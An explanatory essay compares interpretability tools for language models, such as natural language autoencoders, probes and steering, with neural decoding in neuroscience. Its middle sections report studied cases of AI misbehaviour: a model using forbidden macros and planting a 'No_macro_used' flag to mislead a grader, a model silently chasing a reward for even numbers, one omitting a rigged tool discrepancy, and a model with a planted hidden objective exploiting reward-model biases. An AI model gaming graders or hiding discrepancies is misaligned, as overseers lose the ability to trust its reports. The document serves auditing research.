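Chen's team tried to improve what reconstruction rewards, and they show that true information can fail to improve the usual score. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and that the reconstructor must name one direction. The squared error is 0 for the correct direction, 4 for the opposite one and 2 for the others. With no description, any guess has an average error of (0 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the average error is still (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, so writing it doesn't improve the verbalizer's score.

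In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and must use the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points diagonally between right and up, the description "horizontal" is enough to identify the original direction as right, so it earns a reward. Compared with standard training, the descriptions were about as useful, and the share of unsupported claims was lower on all three models: 72 percent instead of 84 for Qwen, 61 instead of 78 for Gemma and 73 instead of 81 for Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported. The researchers note that this reward, too, favours text that predicts the activation over text that the source supports.

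Another approach is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a judge model compared each description with the text before the activation and with four continuations that the target model might have produced. It rated the description's accuracy from 1 to 9, and this rating became part of the verbalizer's reward. Adding the rating to the reward for the last 50 of 550 training steps made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the verbalizer became worse at detecting concepts that researchers had added to the activations.

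When the researchers used the same kind of reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard description wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University Chicago. The supervised description called it an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but much less informative.

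Even the brief version leaves the main difficulty, which is that the explanatory parts of a description go untested. The judge is told to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which it cannot check, when rating a description. The method therefore improves the accuracy of only the identifying parts, and readers who find every checkable detail right may then trust the rest too much.

Dingeto changed the target model instead of the verbalizer. His method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one layer while the target trains. The predictors have to recover content that the developer has chosen in advance, such as which of 64 words occurred recently in the text, and the target's training objective includes their errors:

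total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × predictors' loss

The weight *w* sets how strongly training pushes the target to keep this content easy to decode. An auditor can then train a new probe to check what a verbalizer writes. In Dingeto's template texts, new verbalizers trained on such a model stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, they were right about words in the text only 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent without RECAP.

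The probe was much more reliable than the verbalizer. It rated true claims above false ones 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that keeps the reconstruction score as high as possible. The attacker avoided about 87 percent of the usual loss in score, but the probe still ranked true words above false ones 95 percent of the time, while a probe without RECAP did no better than chance.

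RECAP helped only for the chosen words, and even that benefit faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors. Auditors value autoencoders largely because they can reveal things nobody thought to look for, and a developer cannot choose those in advance. Dingeto also found that altering the monitored layer barely changed the model's behaviour, so the chosen content may be stored there without being used.

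Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), works without a jointly trained reconstructor. It proposes phrases such as "black hole" and prompts the target model to remember each one while reading an unrelated sentence about Paris. It then subtracts the target's usual activations from those recorded during the sentence, and compares the result with the original activation. Because this result comes from the target itself, the phrase can't take on a meaning shared only by two models trained together. Across 2,400 puzzles on each of five models, the better version of the method ranked the unstated concept among its top ten results 55 percent of the time on average. But a phrase like "black hole" only identifies a concept, and doesn't explain what the model is doing with it.

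Šekrst and Geld would keep the autoencoders but change how researchers report their output. They want the identifying and explanatory parts of each description in separate fields, so that readers know which part the reconstruction score supports. Researchers would also publish the error rate for claims they can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims they can't. An explanation would count as a hypothesis until someone had changed the state it describes and seen the model's behaviour change as predicted.

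## Testing whether the system uses the decoded content

If a person's brain uses the information a decoder finds, the decoder's output should be related to the person's behaviour, and changing the brain activity that carries the information should change that behaviour. Neuroscientists have tested both predictions. The first is easier to test because it requires only recording brain activity and behaviour, but the second provides much stronger evidence.

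### Matching a decoder's errors to a person's

In 2007 Williams and colleagues scanned volunteers who were judging which of three categories a shape belonged to. A decoder could recover the category from both the retinotopic cortex, a group of early visual areas laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which processes objects at a later stage. Ritchie and colleagues report that decoding from the LOC worked only when volunteers answered correctly, while decoding from the retinotopic cortex worked whether or not they did.

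A lapse of attention could explain part of this result, since it might both weaken the pattern in the LOC and cause a mistake. But *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) reports that when a volunteer chose the wrong category, the LOC decoder often chose the same one, which inattention alone would not produce. The decoder's mistakes with the retinotopic cortex were unrelated to the volunteers' mistakes.

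The match still does not show that the volunteers used the LOC pattern to make their choice. Another area might have made the choice and sent a signal back to the LOC, and fMRI is too slow to show which came first. Ritchie and colleagues note that activity in V1, which handles simple features such as orientation, can predict whether a person is experiencing a visual illusion, but they do not conclude that V1 represents the illusion. Early processing influences the later processing that determines what the person reports, and other areas may have to convert the information into a different format before the brain can act on it.

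De-Wit and colleagues distinguish between the information an experimenter can receive from a brain area and the information other parts of the brain can receive from it. A classifier can combine voxels from the whole LOC, but it is unclear which brain area could do the same. They also describe a patient, DF, whose V1 still contains a map from which an observer could work out where objects are relative to each other, although DF herself is severely impaired at judging this.

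The negative result for the retinotopic cortex is also hard to interpret. The patterns there may be a by-product that plays no part in recognising shapes, or later areas may transform them into the patterns in the LOC. In the second case, the brain uses the information even though the decoder's mistakes do not match the person's.

A better behavioural test keeps the stimulus the same. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment with images of a rotating transparent cylinder, which seems to reverse direction spontaneously. Activity in the motion area MT, or V5, predicted which direction the viewer reported. The image could not explain this, because it was equally compatible with both directions. But an unrecorded area might have driven both the activity in MT and the report, and Pohl and colleagues point out that observation alone cannot rule this out.

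For language models, the five language-switching conversations are behavioural evidence of this kind. In each, the decoded text mentioned the language the model later used. But researchers cannot repeat the cylinder experiment on a model that has not yet started its reply, because the same text always produces the same activations. Two replies to one prompt differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. To get different activations, researchers must either change the text, which may affect the reply for other reasons, or change the activations directly.

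### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

The best-known direct intervention was also in area MT. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) found that chemical damage to MT makes monkeys worse at judging the direction of movement, that its neurons are sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance, and that electrically stimulating the neurons can change the monkeys' judgments.

Salzman, Britten and Newsome carried out the stimulation experiments, which Cicmil and Krug (2015) describe in *Playing the electric light orchestra*. Neurons in MT that respond most strongly to the same direction of movement sit close together. The researchers inserted an electrode into one such cluster and identified that direction. The monkey then watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together in that direction or the opposite one, and reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. On a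 random half of the trials, the researchers passed a 10-microampere current through the electrode.

The current made the monkeys more likely to report the cluster's preferred direction. This happened for both easy and difficult patterns, as if the researchers had added dots moving that way. The monkeys earned a reward only if they reported the direction the dots were actually moving, so they had no incentive to follow the current.

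The effect was also specific. It disappeared when the experimenters moved the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre. It also disappeared when they raised the current to 80 microamperes, which made the monkeys worse at the task overall. If the current had only startled or distracted the monkeys, it would not have biased them towards the direction that the nearby neurons preferred. Damage to an area provides less specific evidence, because it disrupts every signal the area could be sending. As de-Wit and colleagues note, damage can show that the area matters without showing which aspect of its activity carries the information.

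These experiments also show that a monkey's judgment of motion depends on V5, even though the fMRI classifiers decoded motion better from V1.

In other cases, stimulating neurons that carried relevant information has not affected a judgment. Some MT neurons are sensitive enough to small differences in depth to account for a monkey's performance on a fine depth task. Stimulating MT changed the monkeys' judgments in a coarse depth task but had no effect in the fine one. Cicmil and Krug report a similar result for a neighbouring area whose neurons respond both to visual movement and to signals from the balance organs in the inner ear. Stimulation changed the monkeys' judgments of their heading when they relied on vision but not when they relied on balance, perhaps because the neurons generally responded weakly to balance signals. A decoder could have found depth or heading in these areas, but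 this would not have shown which tasks depended on that information.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because an electric current does not reproduce natural activity. After thousands of training trials, monkeys can detect currents of around 6 to 11 microamperes in every visual area researchers have tested. A trained monkey can therefore respond to activity it would have ignored before training. The motion experiments avoid most of this problem because the researchers never rewarded the monkeys for noticing the current.

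### Removing or replacing part of an activation

Interpretability researchers can intervene on a language model without electrodes. One early approach removes a decoded property from the model's activations and measures how the model's output changes. In the simplest version, a probe finds a direction *v* of length 1 that carries the property, and the researcher subtracts the part of the activation *h* that lies along it:

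*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal to test what information BERT, an early language model from Google, needs to predict missing words. For instance, they tested whether it needs information about parts of speech. How well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how much that property mattered to BERT's predictions. So researchers cannot use probe accuracy to rank, even roughly, which properties the model uses most.

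Removal resembles damage to a brain area, and it can also remove other information that lies along the same direction. Activation patching makes a more specific change. The researcher copies an activation from the model's run on one sentence and inserts it while the model processes another. If an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the activation probably carries the location.

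Researchers often want to know which part of the activation matters, so they patch only one direction and leave the rest alone:

*h*′ = *h*(Colosseum) + [(*h*(Eiffel Tower) − *h*(Colosseum)) · *v*] *v*

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can mislead. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first is 1 for places in Paris and −1 for places in Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in these sentences, although later layers would respond to it if it changed. The real information about location is in a third number, *c*, elsewhere in the model, which is also 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The model answers "Paris" if *c* + 2*b* is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. Now suppose the researcher patches the direction halfway between *a* and *b*, which is (1, 1)/√2:

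| Run on the Colosseum sentence | *a* | *b* | *c* + 2*b* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −1 | 0 | −1 | Rome |
| Both *a* and *b* copied from the Eiffel Tower sentence | 1 | 0 | −1 | Rome |
| Only the halfway direction copied | 0 | 1 | 1 | Paris |

In the last row, the patch converts a difference in *a*, which doesn't affect the model's answer, into a change in *b*, which never differs between the two sentences. This activates a pathway that plays no part in the model's ordinary answer, so the model only seems to store location in the halfway direction. The illusion also occurs when researchers patch several directions at once. In this example, copying both numbers has no effect, which exposes the illusion.

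Even a successful intervention can therefore create a cause that was not there before. This is a particular concern for interventions based on decoded text, because a neural network maps the text to a direction.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened on Claude Opus 4.6 by editing the descriptions from its natural language autoencoder. They began with a case researchers had already studied in Claude Haiku 3.5, which represents possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet before it starts writing it. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

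The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor then rebuilt an activation from each version. Subtracting the original reconstruction from the edited one gave a vector Δ, which the researchers added to the model's real activation *h* at the line break:

*h*′ = *h* + α |*h*| × Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At this strength and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. One steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

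Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that steering succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". At every steering strength, fewer than 80 percent of completions ended in either of the two words. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

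They also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, instead of adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. Replacement is a harsher test because it discards everything in the activation that the description omits. Steering keeps the original activation, and subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share. Replacement did consistently produce "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where they used an autoencoder for the layer at which earlier work had located the planning.

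The experiment shows that the reconstructor turns the word "mouse" into a direction that affects what the model writes several words later. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 had been planning to write "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might make "mouse" more likely in any context. Steering would then have worked even if the model had no plan. The steered line also does not rhyme with "grab it", so the model was not choosing a new rhyme for the first line.

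### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

The second experiment followed a discovery in a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro, a kind of shorthand in computer code, although its instructions prohibited macros. It also added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the decoded text, the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the work. The model's output did not mention a grader.

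To study this kind of reasoning in a simpler setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. A system prompt contained a line of code that gave a small reward for even numbers. The model always produced an odd number without that line, but with it, the model nearly always produced an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the decoded text, the model knew that even numbers earned a reward, suspected a test and had not yet decided what to answer.

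The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers led to a penalty instead. They made the change at the last character of the code, where the reward was most prominent in the descriptions, and averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions of the same activation. They repeated the procedure ten times. Steering with these vectors produced more odd numbers than steering with a random one, and every reply was still a number.

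This is better evidence than the rhyme example because the edited text did not mention odd numbers or any particular number, so the vector could not have worked just by promoting a word from that text. The model had to connect a penalty for even numbers with choosing an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the descriptions capture a belief that precedes the model's choice.

The comparison with a random vector matters because the model's behaviour here is fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the prompt greatly alters how often the model gives even numbers, and tiny numerical differences in how the computer runs the model can do the same. The researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. The user also asked for an odd number, so any disturbance that weakened the influence of the code might bring odd numbers back. The comparison shows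 that a disturbance of the same size is not enough to do this.

Random vectors are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every direction the model uses. A stronger control would use the same kind of edit with a different meaning. For example, changing the description so that even numbers earn a larger reward should not produce more odd numbers. If it did, the vector would be disrupting the model's processing of the code in general, and the effect would not depend on the word "penalty".

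### What the added vector contributes

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation of the reward experiment. The added vector contains the idea of a penalty, so it may affect the model in the same way as an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. They accept that the state affects the model's choice. But the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, and steering would have the same effect in each case.

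The objection also means that the experiment could succeed even if the description gave a false reason for the original behaviour. Suppose the model chose even numbers because it had learned to copy any number pattern in its prompt. Telling it about a penalty could still make it choose odd numbers.

Salzman and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because they chose neurons by recording their responses to real movement, then stimulated those same neurons. The steering vector comes from a reconstructor that learned to match activations to text, and nobody has shown separately that the model's activation changes along that direction when the rewards actually change. Researchers could check this by writing some prompts that reward even numbers and others that penalise them, recording the model's activations on both, and measuring whether the difference between the two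 sets of activations points in the same direction as Δ.

They could also separate what the vector removes from what it adds. Let "neutral" be the same description with every mention of the reward deleted. Then:

edited − original = (neutral − original) + (edited − neutral)

The first bracket removes the reward, and the second adds a penalty. If the model was choosing even numbers because of the reward, steering with the first bracket alone should bring back odd numbers. If only the second bracket does this, the researchers have given the model a new reason to choose odd numbers without showing that it was choosing even ones for the reward. However, subtracting a reward that was never there might also act like a penalty. The researchers could detect this by adding the same vector to a prompt that encourages even numbers in some other way.

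Šekrst and Geld propose a routine test for explanations from autoencoders. A researcher edits one claim in a description and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the reconstruction score does not support the claim, and the researcher marks the claim as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares the result with what the claim predicts.

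The test is easy to run, but it faces an objection that Šekrst and Geld themselves raise about the reward experiment. A false claim may pass because the edited version injects content that the model acts on. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to run the test on claims they know to be false. For the rhyme, they could ask the model for a sentence of ordinary prose, write an invented description in which it plans to end with "rabbit", and change that word to "mouse". If the model then wrote "mouse" about half the time, the success with the couplet would not be evidence of a plan.

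### The ignored tool result

Other methods can check decoded text without using the reconstructor. During its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from software tools. In one test, the user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run some code, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the disagreement.

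The decoded text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph. This method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The graph estimates how strongly each feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. The model's answer drew on both this early result and the tool's result, but more strongly on the early one.

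The graph is useful corroboration because no language model wrote it. A verbalizer might invent a story about an answer calculated in advance, since people do this too, but that would not activate the "91" feature before the tool ran. The graph is much weaker evidence of deception. An early answer could outweigh a later one whether the model noticed the conflict and concealed it, or trusted its own arithmetic and left the conflict out of a short reply.

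An attribution graph is itself an estimate that needs testing. Šekrst and Geld describe such a test on Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". For the arithmetic problem, researchers could similarly suppress the "91" feature and check whether the model then reported 492.

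### The training data behind the Russian replies

In the language-switching case, the check came from the training data rather than the model. The descriptions mentioned Russian so early and persistently that the model did not seem to be drawing a sensible conclusion from evidence. The researchers suspected that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, and they later found such examples.

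This is strong confirmation because the hypothesis was specific and could easily have been wrong. Few other explanations of the Russian replies would have led anyone to look for half-translated training examples. But the examples do not show whether the model switched languages because it represented the user as Russian.

To address that question, the researchers could edit the descriptions to say that the user is a native English speaker, leave any mention of the reply's language unchanged, and steer the model with the difference. If the model switched to English, the part of its state that concerns the user would have some influence on the reply. If it continued in Russian, but editing the reply's language did change its behaviour, the description of the user would look more like something the verbalizer had made up. Training another copy of the model without the faulty examples would show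 whether they were necessary for the behaviour.

### An audit with a known answer

In the cases so far, researchers had to work out afterwards whether the decoded text was right. In the audit of the modified Claude Haiku 3.5, which secretly exploits the supposed biases of reward models, they can compare the text directly with a known answer. The invented Oxford study listed 52 biases, including harmful ones such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The later training taught the model to act on 47 of them.

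Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original research on this model. The agent could always question the model and, depending on the run, could also use the natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models, rather than just listing the habits.

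| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
| Documents from the first stage of training, including the Oxford study | No benefit |
| All training data | Higher success rate |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations throughout the reply. Some descriptions attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The autoencoder's training data contained none of the documents about the Oxford study, so the verbalizer had not learned to write about the study while learning to describe activations. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any setting. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that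 connected them.

Agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. When the later data was available, agents expected to find the cause there and spent most of their time on it. With only the early documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, which made the autoencoder somewhat distracting. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. It was mainly useful for suggesting what the habits had in common.

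Even with a planted objective, the researchers do not know why the model adds chocolate to a particular recipe. After enough practice, it might do so out of habit, without using its knowledge of reward models. The researchers left five biases out of the later training, so the model could have learned about them only from the documents. If it acts on those biases too, habit cannot be the explanation.

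### Models with no known answer

The audit was easier than it would be with an ordinary model, partly because of the layer the researchers chose. They used an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from an autoencoder for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but never reward models. The main Claude autoencoders also read activations from that later point, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not know which layer to choose instead.

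The grading also depended on knowing the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier set of grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a rule that gave it more. An agent could then succeed by finding decoded text that labelled the model's behaviour as exploiting reward-model bias. This is reasonable when everyone knows the label is correct, but with an ordinary model the label itself would need checking.

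A success rate on one modified model also doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose agents with an autoencoder report a hidden objective in 60 percent of audits when there is one and in 30 percent when there isn't. A report would then only double the odds that a model has a hidden objective. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers could run the same agents on the original Haiku 3.5. They could also have the verbalizer for the modified model read activations from the original one. Because this verbalizer started as a copy of the modified model, it might mention reward-model biases whichever model's activations it read.

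Real objectives may be harder to put into words, too. The planted one came with a name and documents explaining it, while an objective that emerged gradually during training might have neither. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model might be unable to verbalise some of what its activations contain, such as the trigger for an implanted hidden behaviour. They report that this has not been an obstacle in their audits so far, but an audit might not reveal what the verbalizer failed to express.

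Šekrst and Geld doubt that auditors can verify decoded text about a production model's hidden objectives, because there is no planted answer to check it against. But auditors can usually test other predictions that follow from an explanation. Suppose the decoded text suggests that a model adds warnings to its answers because it expects graders to reward them. Auditors could give the model credible information that graders ignore warnings, which would remove the supposed reason for adding them without creating a new reason to leave them out. A model that added warnings out of habit, or for the user's benefit, should keep adding them.

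## Whether full access to a model removes the problem

Many critiques of neural decoding arose from slow, coarse or noisy measurements of brains. Some critiques no longer apply when researchers can copy any activation in a model exactly. Others concern what a measurement means, and several of those become more serious as access improves.

### Where better access helps

Exact measurement mainly weakens the critique that decoders miss information. Signals such as those for facial identity can cancel out within a voxel, whereas copying every number in a model's activation avoids this loss. But better measurements would not have corrected the misleading results from V1, because the neurons really did respond to the edge of the image.

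Auditors also read only a small sample of what they can access. An autoencoder covers one layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 tokens per transcript in their evaluation-awareness study. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens would produce 48,000 activations, and a sample of 50 would be about 0.1 percent of them. Describing all of them would require 48 autoencoders and, at 300 tokens per description, produce about 14 million tokens of text.

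Researchers can also generate millions of training examples from a model, whereas 50 hours of recordings from one volunteer is a large dataset in neuroscience. This weakens the critique that a decoder has memorised its examples or can produce only the few kinds of content in its training set. However, more data does not provide the right labels, and a million wrongly labelled examples would only teach the decoder the wrong thing more reliably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that verbalizers trained on questions and answers can learn only from cases where researchers already know what the activations contain, and nobody has such labels for a model's unspoken beliefs.

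Repeatability helps with confounds, meaning other features that vary along with the one under study. Volunteers get tired and remember earlier trials, so their brains never respond quite the same way twice, but a model's weights stay fixed between runs. Researchers can therefore change one word in a conversation and attribute any difference in the activations to that word. They can also train two copies of a model differently and give both the same text, which neuroscientists cannot do with people.

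The critique that decoding shows only correlation is weaker for models because they are easier to intervene on than brains. Stimulating individual clusters of neurons requires surgery, so most studies of human volunteers never test whether the brain uses the decoded information. Anyone with a model's weights can change an activation and run the model again, thousands of times if necessary. The results can still be hard to interpret, for example when an added vector introduces a new cause of the model's behavior.

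Researchers know a language model's exact input, whereas neuroscientists know which story they played to a volunteer but not what else the volunteer noticed or remembered. Knowing the full input weakens the critique that unrecorded influences could explain a decoder's success. It also lets researchers measure how much another reader could infer from the text alone. But it means that anything the decoder finds might come from that text.

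### Where better access makes matters worse

A noisy recording limits what a decoder can find, so success with one is at least informative about which signals are strong. Activations impose much less of a limit. Suppose a decoder *d* can recover the input text *x* from the activations *h*, so that *x* = *d*(*h*). Then for any property *g* that someone could compute from the text,

*g*(*x*) = *g*(*d*(*h*)), and therefore H(*g*(*x*) | *h*) = 0

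The activations leave no uncertainty about the property, even if the target model never computed it, as with the vowel count. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the sensitivity is 1 for every property that varies from text to text.

An activation has more than enough room to encode a short input text. If a vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens, a text of 64 tokens carries at most 64 × log₂ 50,000, or about 1,000 bits. A single activation of 1,600 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 25,600 bits. In practice, the input-inversion experiments recovered texts almost word for word from the activations at all positions, but only roughly from a single activation. The equation therefore applies almost fully to verbalizers that read the activations for a whole text, and less to those that read the activation at one position.

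The second disadvantage is that the decoder is more capable. GPT-1, the language model in the 2023 fMRI decoder, could suggest plausible next words but do little reasoning, whereas a verbalizer built from Claude Opus 4.6 can draw its own conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context contains clues to them, but the verbalizer, rather than the model being decoded, may have inferred these from the clues. As models improve, they will draw such conclusions more easily, which will make the source of a decoded sentence harder to identify.

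The third disadvantage is that auditors lack a trustworthy report to check the decoded text against. In a brain-decoding study, a volunteer can read a decoded sentence and say whether it matches what they were imagining. People forget and sometimes lie, but the volunteer's answer doesn't come from the decoder and is usually good evidence of whether the decoder is right. Auditors often use a verbalizer because the model's own account may be false, so asking the model is a weaker check.

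Suppose a volunteer rejects 95 percent of a decoder's wrong sentences and 5 percent of its right ones. A rejection is then 19 times as likely when the decoder is wrong as when it is right. Suppose also that a model denies suspecting a test in 95 percent of cases where it has no suspicion and in 90 percent of cases where it does. Its denial is then only about 1.06 times (95 / 90) as likely when it has no suspicion as when it does, so the denial is very weak evidence that it has no suspicion.

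Researchers can test how reliable a model's reports are by giving it an internal state they have chosen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, who added vectors to models' activations and found that the models could sometimes report which concepts the vectors represented. This is some evidence that models can describe their internal states. But a model that can name an inserted concept might still be unable or unwilling to report its own beliefs.

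### A microprocessor studied like a brain

The best-known test of whether complete data would be enough used a microprocessor rather than a brain or a neural network. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation from its 3,510 transistors and their connections. The simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

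The chip has most of the advantages that a language model has over a brain. It is deterministic, and researchers can record or change any part of it. Engineers also know how it works. It reads an instruction from memory, carries it out using circuits that store or add numbers, and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording asked whether their analyses would lead to a description like this. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

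Jonas and Kording first removed each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385, or 11 percent, mattered for some games but not others. Transistors perform simple operations such as adding two digits, and one game may need an operation during start-up that another does not, so it would be a mistake to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

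Other analyses were also misleading. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. They suggest that transistor activity and pixel brightness both probably changed with the stage of the game. Another method infers that one signal influences another if it helps to predict it. This method correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, a circuit that holds results, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

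In the analysis closest to decoding, Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns that changed over time, then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Neuroscientists who found such patterns in a brain would probably conclude that the brain represents these variables. That conclusion would have been right for the chip, but the finding did little to explain how the chip processes information.

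### Objections to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a chip. It has far more parallel activity and many kinds of cells, and it evolved without an engineer's plan. But they argue that most of the differences they list should have made the chip easier to analyse. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes a test system that is closer to the brain. Artificial networks roughly resemble biological ones and learn complex tasks, yet researchers can observe and manipulate them completely. She argues that neuroscientists should test their usual tools on these networks because they have little evidence that the tools work on brains.

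The choice of behaviours is a more serious weakness, because starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can choose much narrower tasks for a language model, such as completing one rhyme. The study therefore gives more reason to design experiments carefully than to doubt what they can achieve.

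Removing one part at a time also has limits that better data cannot overcome. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* explains that parts of a network depend on each other, so damage to one part can affect others that have no direct connection to it. Testing every part separately would still miss some of these dependencies. If two transistors can each do the same job, removing either one has no effect, and both appear useless. To find such cases, a researcher would have to remove transistors in pairs, and 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs.

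Jonas and Kording also set a demanding standard, since they wanted the analyses to explain how the chip computes. Their study shows that a complete recording and a correct decoder can still fail to explain this, but not everyone who uses a decoder needs such an explanation. Someone who only wanted to know when the chip was writing to memory could have used the pattern that follows the read-write signal.

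### What interpretability can borrow from cognitive neuroscience

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, accept that AI systems are more accessible than brains but argue that interpretability and neuroscience face the same difficulties in explaining what they find. They say interpretability researchers too often assume they have explained a behaviour once they have found the part of the model that affects it. For example, other researchers located layers of a GPT model that carry factual information, but editing those layers did not reliably change the facts as expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have misunderstood what the layers do with the information.

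They recommend explaining a model at four levels, adapted from work by the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio in 1976. Their example is how a model recalls facts:

- **The task.** Given a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", the model has to supply "Paris".
- **The algorithm.** The model might raise the scores of words linked to the subject, such as "Paris" and "euro", and of words linked to the relation, such as "Paris" and "Rome". It then chooses the word with the highest total.
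- **The basic operations.** Each increase might come from a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the input and another that supplies the associated information.
- **The implementation.** Particular parts of the network, such as the MLP layers, carry out these operations.

Findings at one level limit what is plausible at the others. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood each circuit's function better only after proposing the steps of the computation.

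By this standard, a decoded sentence such as "the model thinks this is a test" is at most a starting point. It doesn't specify which clues the model combined, how it combined them or what it did with the result. Vilas and colleagues cite the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that words like "encode" and "represent" can fill a gap in an explanation without describing any process. "Thinks" can do the same in a verbalizer's output, where fluent wording makes the gap easier to overlook.

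Vilas and colleagues also warn against expecting data alone to produce explanations. They discuss the Human Connectome Project, an effort to map the brain's connections, whose supporters hoped that detailed maps would lead to explanations of mental abilities. They quote a verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason is that different circuits can implement the same ability. Another is that researchers who claim to start without a theory still have to choose what to measure.

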